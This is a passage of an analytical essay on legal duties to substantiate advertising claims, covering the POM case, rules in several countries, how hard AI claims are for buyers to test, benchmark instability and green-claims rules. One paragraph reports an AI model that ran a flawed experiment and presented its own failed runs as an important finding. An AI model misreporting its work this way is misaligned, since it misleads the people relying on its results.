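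Four of the five FTC commissioners found 36 of POM's advertisements and promotional items false or misleading. Some of these items described the research as "promising", "initial" or "preliminary", but the Commission decided that one or two such adjectives did not change the net impression when the results sounded so positive. The word "assisted" could fail to qualify an AI claim for the same reason. The Commission asked whether at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers would probably take the claim from the advertisement, so a seller can be liable for a reading that most buyers don't share.

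POM argued that the FTC's order violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The court upheld the finding of deception because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The order also barred POM from claiming in future that any product treated or prevented a disease unless it had at least two randomised trials to support the claim. US law requires restrictions on commercial speech to be a reasonable fit with the government's purpose, and the court accepted a requirement of one trial but rejected a blanket requirement of two.

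The court gave several reasons. The FTC's own experts had testified that the heart-disease claims needed two trials, but that one could be enough for the claims about prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The FTC had required two trials in earlier orders, such as those on painkillers, because of particular difficulties, including how subjective pain is. Srinivasan also imagined a supplement whose benefit had been established by one large, flawless trial and supported by a wealth of other research. Under the FTC's order, the seller could not have told buyers about the benefit without adding, misleadingly, that the evidence was inconclusive. The FTC may still require two trials where it can justify them.

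POM's former president, Matthew Tupper, argued that he had not known the advertisements were misleading. The court held that the FTC did not need to prove knowledge when it sought only an order and no money. A marketing manager who honestly believes the engineers' estimate of an AI's accuracy could therefore face such an order.

### Evidence duties in other countries

Other legal systems impose similar duties, but they differ on when the evidence must exist and on what happens if the seller stays silent.

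| Where | Who must prove what | When | If the seller produces nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The FTC must show that the seller lacked a reasonable basis | The seller must have its evidence before the claim runs | The seller has broken Section 5, and the FTC can seek an order |
| European Union | The trader must support a factual claim if a court or authority asks | During the proceedings | The court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate |
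| United Kingdom (advertising code) | The advertiser must hold documents that prove its objective claims | Before publication | The Advertising Standards Authority may rule the claim misleading |
| Canada | The advertiser must prove that it based a performance claim on an adequate and proper test | Before the claim | A court or the Competition Tribunal may order it to stop and pay a penalty |
| Japan | The seller must supply data showing reasonable grounds for a claim about quality | Within 15 days of a demand | The law deems the claim misleading |
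| South Korea | The seller must be able to verify its factual claims | Within 15 days of a request, unless the KFTC extends the period | The KFTC may suspend the advertisement until the data arrive |

Article 12 of the UCPD gives judges the most discretion. EU countries must let their courts or authorities demand evidence, but only where this seems appropriate in the particular case, given the trader's legitimate interests. The article does not require the trader to hold the evidence before advertising, so a test completed during the proceedings could still count. The UK's advertising code is closer to the American rule because it requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence before they publish.

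Canada's Competition Act expressly places the burden of proof for statements about a product's performance, efficacy or length of life on the person who makes them. In 2013, an Ontario court ruled on advertisements by Rogers, a telephone company, which said that customers of its Chatr brand would have fewer dropped calls than customers of newer rivals. The court found that the claim was not false, but that in some cities Rogers had not tested it properly before making it. Rogers later had to pay a C$500,000 penalty.

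South Korea's Fair Labeling and Advertising Act appears milder. In the English text published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, which includes amendments up to 2010, a seller's failure to provide evidence can lead to suspension of the advertisement but does not by itself make the claim false. To impose corrective measures or a fine, the KFTC must find that the advertisement deceives or misleads consumers and may undermine fair trade. A buyer who wins such a finding can claim damages, and the firm cannot defend itself by saying it was not negligent. The KFTC can also publish the evidence firms submit, except for trade secrets, which would let rivals and journalists examine it.

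Japan has gone furthest in shifting the burden of proof to sellers. In 2003 its Fair Trade Commission gained the power to demand data from a seller whose claim about a product's quality looks doubtful, and in 2009 that power passed to the new Consumer Affairs Agency. If the seller does not produce reasonable grounds in time, the agency can issue an order without showing that the claim is wrong. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2022 after a supplement seller challenged it as a violation of free expression.

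### One claim under US and Japanese procedure

Suppose a small company advertises, "Our AI app identifies 95% of skin conditions." It has tested the app on 2,000 photographs that dermatologists took in one clinic. The photographs showed 20 common conditions, and the app correctly identified the condition in 1,900 of them, or 95%.

In the United States, FTC staff would start by working out what the claim means to buyers. Some would think the app recognises 95% of all skin conditions. Others would expect it to be right 95 times in 100 when they photograph a rash at home in poor light. The company's test supports neither reading, because it covered only 20 conditions and used clinic photographs. In *Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become AI-Washing Challenges*, the advertising lawyers Lustigman and Greenbaum (2026) recommend asking of any "95% accurate" claim how the seller measured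 accuracy, on what data and under what conditions. They stress that the reasonable-basis standard is the same for AI as for other products. They also warn against relying on a supplier's marketing material, which matters if the company has licensed the model.

The staff would then send an access letter or a civil investigative demand and review the company's response. Since this is a health claim, the company needs competent and reliable scientific evidence. The FTC's general preference for randomised trials suits a claim that a product improves health. For a claim that an app recognises a disease, experts would more probably want its results compared with dermatologists' diagnoses, on the kinds of people and photographs it will be used on. The clinic test does not meet that standard.

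If the company declined to settle, the FTC would have to prove in its own tribunal or in court that the advertisement made the claim, that the evidence was inadequate and that the claim was material. That can take years. The FTC filed its complaint against POM in September 2010, and the appeals court ruled in January 2015. If the app passed a better test in the meantime, the company would still have broken the law, but the FTC might drop the matter or ask for a narrower order.

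In Japan the agency would demand evidence for the claim, and the company would have 15 days to submit it. The clinic test is the sort of objective evidence the agency accepts. But the agency also asks whether the evidence matches the claim, and 20 conditions in one clinic do not match "95% of skin conditions". The agency would give the company a chance to explain itself and could then order it to stop making the claim, tell consumers that it was misleading and prevent a repetition.

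A better test on day 40 would come too late to prevent the order. It could still affect the surcharge, because in deciding the surcharge the law only presumes that the claim was misleading, and the company can rebut this with later evidence. The surcharge is normally 3% of up to three years' sales, so it would be 6 million yen on sales of 200 million yen. A company with sales below 50 million yen would pay none.

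Under Japan's procedure, the regulator can act without first arguing over what evidence experts require, and the advertisement comes down sooner. The procedure also puts an honest but disorganised firm at greater risk. An American company gets a full hearing, and its advertisement may keep running in the meantime.

### Objections to the duty

The cost of testing weighs most on small firms. If a proper test of a rice cooker costs 50 million won, a maker that sells 100,000 cookers spends 500 won on each. A maker that sells 1,000 spends 50,000 won on each, which is more than the 40,000 won that the shop in the earlier example charged for the "AI-assisted" model. US law allows for this to some extent, because the cost of developing evidence is one of the six factors. POM raised the objection too, and the court replied that an advertiser who cannot afford a trial can make a more modest claim and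 disclose the limits of its research. That answer suited POM, which had sponsored dozens of studies, better than it suits a small firm. Both firms' claims will be true, but a small firm that follows the court's advice will be advertising "tested on 20 common conditions" beside a richer rival's "95%".

How much this matters depends on the kind of claim. The maker of a cooker already knows whether it contains a trained model and what the model controls, so it need do little more than keep the design documents to support a presence claim and much of a role claim. Evidence for performance, comparison and outcome claims is expensive.

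A second objection is that the duty suppresses true claims. Beales, Muris and Pitofsky (2012), in *In Defense of the Pfizer Factors*, argued that a regulator must weigh the harm of allowing a false claim against the harm of blocking a true one. All three had held senior posts at the FTC, and Pitofsky ran its consumer-protection bureau when the agency began applying the doctrine in the early 1970s. They supported the flexible standard and accused the FTC of replacing it with requirements like those for new drugs. As an example of the older approach, they cited Kellogg's 1984 claim that high-fibre diets could reduce the risk of cancer, which the FTC and the National Cancer Institute defended against objections from the Food and Drug Administration.

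The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* similarly argues that health information about cereals would have done little harm if wrong and enormous good if right. In Kelley Drye's *Free Speech in the Fog of Scientific Uncertainty*, the law professor Jane Bambauer argues that regulators regularly overlook the harm of prohibiting a claim that may be true, although this is one of the Pfizer factors. More recently, Keller and Heckman's *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules* criticised the 2022 health guidance for requiring clinical trials without first considering the factors.

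These critics mostly object to how strictly the FTC applies the duty, and they would keep the factors. The POM court addressed part of their concern when it rejected the two-trial rule because the rule could keep useful and truthful information from consumers. Cereal is also a favourable example for the critics, since few people come to harm by eating more bran, while someone whose app mistakes a melanoma for a mole may put off seeing a doctor. For an "AI-assisted" rice cooker, the harm from a false claim and the benefit of a true one are both small, so the factors point to a modest standard.

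The oldest complaint is that nobody can tell in advance what is "reasonable". According to the Duke note, an advertiser could weigh every factor carefully, and the FTC could weigh the same factors and reach the opposite result. The note also questions whether Congress intended such a rule. During the debates on the 1938 law that extended the FTC's powers to consumer protection, Senator Burton Wheeler said that the agency could ordinarily do nothing about a manufacturer who honestly called his rayon the best in the world.

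Wheeler's example would probably count as puffery today, and the 1984 statement limits the duty to objective claims. The main answer to the vagueness objection is that the standard follows the practice of each field, so a seller can ask a competent engineer or doctor what test they would trust. This works well where a profession has settled methods, but less well for a new kind of product, where the experts have not agreed on a test. Courts can also hold the government to the flexibility that sellers complain about. In the Bayer case, the judge replied that "something less may do" when the government insisted on randomised, placebo-controlled and double-blind trials of the specific product in the population the advertising addressed.

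## Why AI claims are hard for buyers to test

The FTC created the evidence duty in Pfizer partly because a manufacturer can check a claim more easily than its customers can. The size of that advantage depends on the quality the claim describes. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, such as the style of a dress, which shoppers can judge before they buy, from experience qualities, such as the taste of canned tuna, which they can judge only by using the product. Nelson argued that this difference affects how much power buyers have over advertisers. A shop that advertises red dresses but stocks only blue ones loses the sale when shoppers arrive, while a cannery that lies about its tuna makes one sale before it loses the customer.

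Buyers cannot judge some qualities even after use and have to take them on trust. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called these credence qualities. Surgery is the classic example, since a patient feels the same after losing a healthy appendix as after losing a diseased one. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* adds the example of new brake shoes, which work equally well whether or not the old ones needed replacing. A bad result can mislead buyers too. Pain in a wisdom tooth doesn't prove that the dentist missed something, because the tooth may have been sound at the last check-up.

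Most products have qualities of several kinds, so *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) applied the terms "search," "experience" and "credence" to single attributes instead of whole goods. The size of an AI rice cooker is a search attribute, the taste of its rice is an experience attribute, and whether the AI affects that taste is a credence attribute.

### How false labels drive out true ones

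Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what can happen when only the sellers know how good their products are. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at 1.5 times that, so every car could be sold at a price that benefits both. But buyers can't see the quality of any particular car. At a price of 1, only the owners of cars below 1 will sell. Those cars average 0.5, which makes them worth 0.75 on average to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price up to 2, the cars on offer are worth on average only three-quarters of the price to buyers, so no car is sold.

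Akerlof drew a lesson about dishonesty. Its cost includes the money that cheated buyers lose and also the honest business that never takes place.

The same reasoning applies to the "AI-assisted" rice cooker. Suppose a model that improves the rice costs its maker 30,000 won per cooker, and buyers who could be sure of the improvement would pay 40,000 won more. A rival prints the same label on an ordinary cooker at almost no cost. If buyers know that half the labelled cookers are ordinary but can't tell which, they will pay at most 20,000 won extra. The honest maker then loses at least 10,000 won per cooker by including the model, so it drops the model. All the labelled cookers are now ordinary, and informed buyers pay nothing extra for the label.

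Buyers in Akerlof's market at least know the average quality. Rice-cooker buyers who never find out which labels were empty can't work out the proportion, so they may keep paying 40,000 won. The honest maker then earns 10,000 won on each label and the rival earns nearly 40,000, so the rival can undercut the honest maker's price. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes this worry among customers of experts, who wonder even after paying whether they paid for a service that nobody provided.

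Market remedies such as guarantees and brand names depend on buyers noticing when a product has failed. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, tested several remedies in a laboratory market. Holding sellers liable for inadequate service made a large difference, but letting them build a reputation made little.

An evidence duty doesn't depend on buyers noticing anything, and one test by the maker replaces thousands by customers. But as the title of Darby and Karni's article implies, the best amount of fraud is not zero, because past some point preventing it costs more than it saves. The case for an evidence duty is therefore strongest for credence qualities that buyers pay a lot for, and weak for qualities they can see in the shop.

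### Placing environmental and AI claims on the scale

Environmental claims are mostly about credence qualities. A bottle made from recycled plastic holds water as well as one made from new plastic, and its carbon footprint comes from oil fields, power stations and lorries that the buyer never visits. *Credence attributes*, from the Australian state agency Consumer Affairs Victoria, includes food labels such as "organic" and "free-range" in the same group. A few environmental claims are easier to check. Anyone can see whether a cucumber is wrapped in plastic, and a household can measure a refrigerator's electricity use with a cheap meter.

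AI claims vary more in how easily buyers can test them. A dictation program is an experience good because its users know what they said and can see what it typed. After a week, they have a fair idea of whether it can handle their accent. Buyers of a robot vacuum cleaner also soon find out if it sucks up socks.

Buyers learn much less from using a product when they never find out the right answer. Teachers use AI-text detectors, the kind of product behind the FTC's case against the firm Workado, because they do not know who wrote an essay. If an AI wrote 20 of 200 essays and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it will flag 19 of the AI's essays and 9 of the 180 that students wrote. Almost a third of the flagged students will be innocent. They will deny cheating, but so will many of the guilty ones, so a teacher can use the detector for years without discovering its error rate.

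Buyers face the same difficulty with expert work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the other models. Researchers who knew how to run such an experiment spotted the mistake, but a customer who had bought the tool because they lacked that skill would probably have accepted the finding.

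Rare failures are also hard to detect through use. Suppose an app for checking moles fails once in 1,000 uses. A user would need about 3,000 uses to have a 95% chance of meeting one failure, and might not recognise it until the mole had become a tumour. Fifty uses without a failure would be almost as likely if the app failed once in 200 uses as if it failed once in 1,000.

### How many trials a buyer would need

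Even when users know the right answers, they need many trials to tell a good tool from a mediocre one. A tool that is right 95% of the time makes no errors in 20 trials about 36% of the time (0.95 to the 20th power). For a tool that is right 98% of the time, the figure is about 67%. A run of 20 without errors is therefore weak evidence that a buyer has the better tool, and a single error is weak evidence that they don't, because the better tool also makes at least one error in about a third of such runs.

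Suppose the seller advertises 98% accuracy and the true figure is 95%. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim and want an 80% chance of catching a false one. By the usual approximation, meeting those standards takes about 190 trials with known answers. Over that many trials, a 98% accurate tool would make about four errors and a 95% accurate tool nine or ten. Someone who used the tool once a week would need more than three and a half years to complete the trials.

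The number of trials needed also depends on what the buyer assumes or knows at the start. The 190 trials are enough for someone who starts by believing the seller and looks for evidence against the claim. Someone who assumes the tool is 95% accurate until the seller shows otherwise needs about 250. A shopper with no published figures for two rival tools, one 95% accurate and the other 98%, needs about 460 trials of each to tell them apart.

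### Measuring what the AI added

A role or comparison claim is also hard to test because the buyer sees only the finished product. To learn what the AI in a rice cooker contributes, the owner would have to cook the same rice with the model switched off, and few appliances allow this. Someone who writes a letter with an AI program can't make a fair comparison by writing it again without the program, because the first attempt would influence the second.

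The problem is hard even for specialists in testing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) analyses how much job-related tests reveal about candidates who may use AI. Suppose the AI gives everybody a minimum chance *c* of passing a question, whatever their own skill. To measure people whose skill matches the questions' difficulty as precisely as before, the test needs (1 + *c*)/(1 − *c*) times as many questions. That is one and a half times as many if *c* is 0.2, and three times as many if *c* is 0.5. The loss of precision is greater for people whose skill is below the level of the question, because those with no skill and those with a little pass at nearly the same rate. The formula concerns the person's share of the work, but an "AI-assisted" label is a claim about the same mixture of human and AI work, and a tester who wants to isolate the AI's share also has to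 separate the two.

### Why experts get unstable figures

Professional testers have more time and more questions than buyers, yet their figures for the same AI can differ widely. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, with small changes to names, the order of clauses or the details of a picture. The researchers, who work at Google, built the exam from questions that at least one model had got wrong, and kept a group only if at least three of four people could answer the original version.

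The team asked every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The team then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 right answers out of 16, and the same five models averaged 86%.

One product can have several accurate scores. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 96.8% chance of answering correctly on a single try, a 100% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries at a question, and an 85.8% chance of being right all 16 times. An advertiser could print any of these figures as a test result, so the gap between them matters more for advertising than the scores themselves. The exam's questions were chosen to expose models' mistakes, so the scores would probably be higher on a random selection of easy questions.

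Performance depended on the exact question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which produced 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three variants produced 11 failures combined. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had only one troublesome variant. A seller's tests could easily miss the wording, lighting or type of photograph that a particular customer uses.

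Buyers are also likely to test the wrong things. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people were least accurate on mathematics and reasoning and most accurate on pictures, while the models were best at mathematics and worst at pictures. Errors of visual perception caused about 73% of the models' wrong answers. A shop owner who tests an AI on a difficult sum and gets the right answer will naturally assume that it can count the tins on a shelf, and may be wrong.

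A model's performance also depends on its settings. Many models can use more or less computation for "thinking" before they answer. When the researchers reduced this effort from high to low on Gemini 4 Carbon, its score on the strictest measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1%, and its score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A company that builds an app on somebody else's model pays for that computation. To save money, it could test the app at high effort and sell it at low effort without changing anything on the customer's screen.

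Models also change after the test. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions in the summer of 2026, but by the main evaluation Google had withdrawn it and was redirecting requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left the old model out of their main results. An app that relied on Gemini 3.5 Flash would have changed models too, perhaps without its customers or even its seller noticing. Performance can differ greatly between versions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the strictest measure, and Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

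Updates usually improve AI products, which makes old performance figures too low, but they also make comparisons between products go out of date. A seller's claim to beat every rival may be true in January and false by March, even if the seller's own product hasn't changed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects as well as a paid professional. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best score on the index rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months.

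### Chosen benchmarks and hidden workers

Sellers often support performance claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and can choose which ones to quote. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra led overall, 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, and its 170 in mathematics was a record. Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164, so each company could truthfully call its model the leader.

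Benchmarks vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Epoch AI had reviewed eight more of them. It verified one, found three flawed, and could not assess four because their makers had published too little information. If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the internet, a model may have been trained on them, and its score then partly measures memory. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark. Kelly and colleagues guarded against both problems by keeping 432 of their 544 questions private.

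Tests on private material can produce low scores. In September 2026, Specific Labs tested coding agents on software that it had licensed from real businesses and that was not available online (*Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026). The best agent, running on Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. The test had only ten tasks, so the figure would probably change a good deal with another ten, and Specific Labs chose the tasks itself.

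A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good work for a customer. In October, Hong and colleagues found that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on Epoch AI's own tasks, and they stressed that a human employee would have had to revise or redo all of the work. They had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. Hong repeated the exercise with newer models in November (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026), and again none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A buyer who had consulted Epoch AI's benchmark index, where the two were roughly level, would have expected them to perform about equally.

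Testing a product's output can fail to show whether people are secretly doing the work. Suppose an app claims to read receipts with AI, and a tester finds that it reads 990 out of 1,000 correctly. That supports a claim of 99% accuracy, but the tester still doesn't know whether a model read the receipts or clerks typed them in. The delay before each answer may offer a clue, but a seller could disguise it. Nate's shopping app, which allegedly used contract workers, could have passed any test of whether the right product arrived.

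### What a regulator can test

A regulator can test AI claims much more easily than a buyer can. Kelly and colleagues ran each model 3,264 times, for a total of nearly 59,000 runs across 18 models. If each run cost 100 won, testing one model would cost about 330,000 won, far less than the 50 million won assumed earlier for a proper test of a rice cooker. A program could run 190 trials in an afternoon, while a weekly user would need more than three years. Thousands of runs can also give a fairly precise result. The margin of error on GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score was about 1.5 percentage points either way.

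Few environmental claims offer anything comparable. To compare a reusable mug with paper cups, an analyst does a life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. If making the mug emits 500 grams of carbon dioxide and making each paper cup emits 10, the mug breaks even after 50 drinks without washing. If people wash it after every drink and each wash emits 5 grams, it breaks even after 100. The analyst has to assume how often people wash the mug, how hot the water is, where the electricity comes from and how long the mug lasts. Repeating the calculation won't show which assumptions are right. Gathering the data can take months, because much of it belongs to suppliers in other countries.

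On this comparison, regulators should find it easier to disprove an AI accuracy claim than a carbon claim. The advantage shrinks when nobody has a list of correct answers. Even with questions about mugs and coloured letters that people found easy, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 question groups after an audit found ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar faults. For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare every piece of work with one that a professional was paid to produce. Using another AI as the judge would be cheaper, but in Epoch AI's November tests the models preferred their own output to better human work.

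Physical products still have the ordinary costs of testing. A regulator can't send 3,264 requests to a rice cooker and would have to test it by cooking rice.

| Claim | Buyer, in ordinary use | Outside tester | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bottle is 50% recycled plastic | Cannot tell | Has to follow the suppliers' records | Depends on the suppliers' honesty |
| A mug has a lower carbon footprint than paper cups | Cannot tell | Can estimate it slowly, with many assumptions | Has the same difficulty, with better data on its own factory |
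| A rice cooker contains a trained model | Cannot tell | Can examine the software, with some effort | Knows |
| A dictation program is 98% accurate | Gets a rough idea | Can test it cheaply | Can test it cheaply |
| A text detector is 98% accurate | Cannot tell | Can test it on texts of known origin | Can do the same |
| AI does most of the work in a service | Cannot tell | Can seldom tell from the results | Knows from its design and staff records |

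For the last claim in the table, an AI seller can check its own claim more easily than a seller of recycled bottles can, because the app company knows how many clerks it employs, while the bottle maker has to trust a chain of other firms. An outside tester doesn't have the app company's staffing information and can't get it by running the product. Outside testers also lack access to older versions of a model. A regulator that investigates an advertisement six months after it ran may learn little about what customers bought by testing today's software, unless the seller kept the old version or its test results.

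## How the rules on environmental claims work

The rules on environmental claims deal mostly with wording and with who has to vouch for a claim. This may be because regulators can check few carbon claims by direct testing, whereas they can check a dictation program by running it.

Five texts contain most of these rules. The oldest is the FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), usually called the Green Guides, which the FTC first issued in 1992 and updated in 1996 and 1998. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its Green Claims Code, which gives advertisers six principles, in September 2021. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) amends the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD). The European Commission had intended a second law, the Green Claims Directive, to work alongside it. Canada added environmental provisions to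 its Competition Act in June 2024.

| Text | Legal force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Green Guides (US) | Guidance | The 2012 text still stood in July 2026, though the FTC had opened a review in December 2022 |
| Green Claims Code (UK) | Guidance | In use, but since April 2025 the ban it explains has come from a new statute |
| Directive 2024/825 (EU) | Binding, through national laws | Has applied since 27 September 2026 |
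| Green Claims Directive (EU) | Would have been binding | Never adopted; in November 2026 the Commission proposed to withdraw it |
| Competition Act amendments (Canada) | Binding | The government moved to cut them back from November 2025 |

### Fixing what a word means

Under the FTC's Green Guides, a seller may label an item "recyclable" without qualification only if recycling facilities for it are available to at least 60% of the consumers or communities where the seller markets it. The claim therefore depends on whether people have somewhere to recycle the item, not just on whether a factory is able to reuse the material.

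A firm that sells a container only in Missouri can therefore call it recyclable if enough Missourians have a collection site, even if few other Americans do. A firm that sells a cardboard package nationwide, with facilities below the 60% mark, can't call it recyclable without qualification. Adding "where facilities exist" isn't enough, because buyers still don't learn that the facilities are uncommon. The firm could write that the package may not be recyclable in the buyer's area. If only a few communities can recycle it, the firm has to state that too.

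The Guides treat "degradable" similarly. Without further explanation, the word means that the whole item will break down completely within a reasonably short time, which for ordinary rubbish is at most one year after customary disposal. A plant pot that rots in the soil during the growing season can be called degradable. A maker of rubbish bags can't justify the claim by burying samples in soil and watching them decompose, because households send the bags to landfills and incinerators. Like the skin app's clinic test, the burial test measured the product in conditions the buyer won't reproduce.

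These definitions rest on the FTC's view of how reasonable consumers read each word, so the 60% line is a judgement, not a scientific finding. Sellers can look up the definitions instead of commissioning a survey. However, *After years pondering FTC releases marketers green guides*, from the business site Trellis, notes that the FTC gave no guidance on "sustainable", "natural" or "organic", either because it lacked a sufficient basis or because it wanted to avoid contradicting other agencies.

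### Unqualified general claims

The FTC thinks buyers may take "eco-friendly" to mean that a product has far-reaching environmental benefits, or even that it does no environmental harm. Since hardly any seller could support all of those readings, the Green Guides advise against using the term without qualification.

A seller can limit the claim with an explanation. "Eco-friendly: made with recycled materials" is acceptable if the explanation is prominent, the whole item apart from minor parts is recycled, and nothing else in the advertisement misleads. Using recycled material must also make the product better for the environment overall, which is the hardest condition to meet. If the recycled version takes much more energy to make, the seller may fail this condition even though the material is recycled.

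An advertisement can also make an environmental claim through pictures. The Guides give an imaginary example in which a laser printer sits in a bird's nest in a dense forest, with the words "Buy our printer. Make a change." The text makes no environmental claim, but the FTC considers the advertisement deceptive because the forest suggests that the printer is good for the environment.

The European Union reached a similar position by adding the practice to the UCPD's blacklist, which lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The claim "climate-friendly packaging" is now unlawful on its own. A statement that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources is specific, so the ban does not cover it. Any explanation that makes a claim specific must appear on the same medium as the claim, such as the package or the online sales page. A seller who prints "eco-friendly"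 on a carton and explains it only on a website would probably break the rule. CosmeticOBS's *Claims in Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2026), a report on a webinar by French consumer-protection officials, quotes the definition of a generic claim as one made "in written or oral form". A wordless forest scene would therefore probably escape this blacklist entry, though it could still break the general ban.

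A seller in the EU can also use a general term lawfully by showing "recognised excellent environmental performance", which means meeting the criteria of the EU Ecolabel or another official scheme, or reaching the top class under EU law. A refrigerator in energy class A, for example, may be called "energy efficient". The performance has to match the claim, so a product with the EU Ecolabel can't be sold as "biodegradable" on that basis if the label's criteria for such products don't cover biodegradability. "Sustainable" is harder to justify this way because the EU's legislators took it to include social conditions, which an environmental award doesn't cover.

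A precise figure can mislead as much as a vague word. In one FTC example, a manufacturer raises the recycled fibre in a rug from 2% to 3% and advertises "50% more recycled content than before". The arithmetic is correct, but buyers will think the change is significant. The FTC also rejects "eco-smart" for a petrol lawn mower whose fuel efficiency has improved by a tenth of a percent.

### Claims about a part

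The word "recyclable" on a packaged shower curtain could refer to the curtain or the plastic around it. Under the Green Guides, the claim is therefore deceptive if any part of either can't be recycled, except for minor, incidental components. Because of that exception, a drinks bottle made entirely of recycled plastic can be labeled "recycled" even if its cap is made of new plastic.

That exception does not apply if a small part prevents the rest from being recycled. An unqualified claim is then deceptive, however little the part weighs. The FTC therefore considers how a component affects the claim as well as how big it is.

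Directive 2024/825 also blacklists environmental claims about a whole product or business that are true of only part of it. A trader can't say that a product is "made with recycled material" when only the packaging is. A company can't suggest that it runs on renewable energy while several of its sites burn fossil fuels, but it may report that its total use of fossil fuels has fallen if the figure is accurate and verifiable. South Korea's example of the bed with a certified mattress follows the same principle.

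### The whole life of a product

One of the six principles in the UK's Green Claims Code is that claims must consider the full life cycle of the product or service. A firm may still advertise an improvement at one stage, as long as the claim doesn't mislead buyers about the total environmental effect. Firms don't need a complete life-cycle assessment for every claim.

Suppose the maker of the reusable mug from the previous section cuts factory emissions from 500 grams of carbon dioxide per mug to 400. It could fairly advertise "20% less carbon to manufacture than our previous mug", but the same evidence wouldn't support a claim that the mug is better for the climate than paper cups. If each paper cup emits 10 grams and each wash emits 5, a buyer still has to use the mug 80 times to offset its factory emissions, and some buyers will lose it before then.

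The FTC also accepts partial analysis in some cases. A drinks company that uses 25% less plastic in its bottles, and changes nothing else, can probably support the claim "environmentally-friendly improvement" by studying only the effects of using less plastic. If the lighter bottle needs a different plastic or more energy to make, the company may have to study those effects too.

According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, the proposed Green Claims Directive would have required sellers across the EU to show that an advertised effect was significant over the product's life cycle, and to identify whether an improvement in one respect made another significantly worse. The proposal did not demand a single method or a full life-cycle analysis for every type of claim. The Austrian Federal Economic Chamber, which represents businesses, objected that certain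 claims would still have needed a full analysis, requiring a lot of data, time and money (WKÖ, 2026). Both descriptions can be right, because a claim about one material is easier to support than a claim about a product's total footprint.

### Carbon offsets

An offset is a payment for reducing or absorbing emissions somewhere else, which the buyer subtracts from its own. Suppose a flight emits 200 kilograms of carbon dioxide per passenger, and the airline pays a forestry project to absorb the same amount. By this accounting the total is zero, and the airline wants to advertise the flight as "climate neutral".

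The EU's blacklist bars an airline from calling a flight climate neutral on the basis of offsets. The legislators reasoned that such a claim leads passengers to believe that the flight itself does no harm. They also reasoned that a reduction elsewhere is not equivalent to cutting the product's own emissions. A seller may call a product climate neutral only on the basis of its actual life-cycle impact. The airline may still say that it pays for a forestry project with every ticket, as long as this doesn't mislead anyone.

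The American approach is milder. The FTC allows offset claims under certain conditions. Sellers must measure the reductions by reliable scientific and accounting methods and must not sell the same reduction twice. If the reductions won't happen for two years or more, they must say so prominently. They also can't sell a reduction that the law already required. In the FTC's example, a company sells offsets from methane captured at a landfill where state law already requires the capture. The claim is deceptive because the customer's payment doesn't lead to any additional reduction.

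Promises about the future fall under a separate EU rule. A company that advertises "carbon neutral by 2040" needs public, verifiable targets and a realistic plan with resources behind it, and an independent expert must check its progress regularly. This rule is not on the blacklist, so an authority must assess each case on its facts.

### Seals and private labels

Before the EU rules changed, a company could design its own green leaf for a package, and buyers had no easy way to tell it from an official mark. Directive 2024/825 bans sustainability labels unless a public authority established them or they are based on a certification scheme. The scheme must have public terms, and a third party independent of both the scheme's owner and the trader must monitor compliance. The EU Ecolabel qualifies, but a company's own uncertified leaf does not, even if every product that carries it is better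 for the environment than average.

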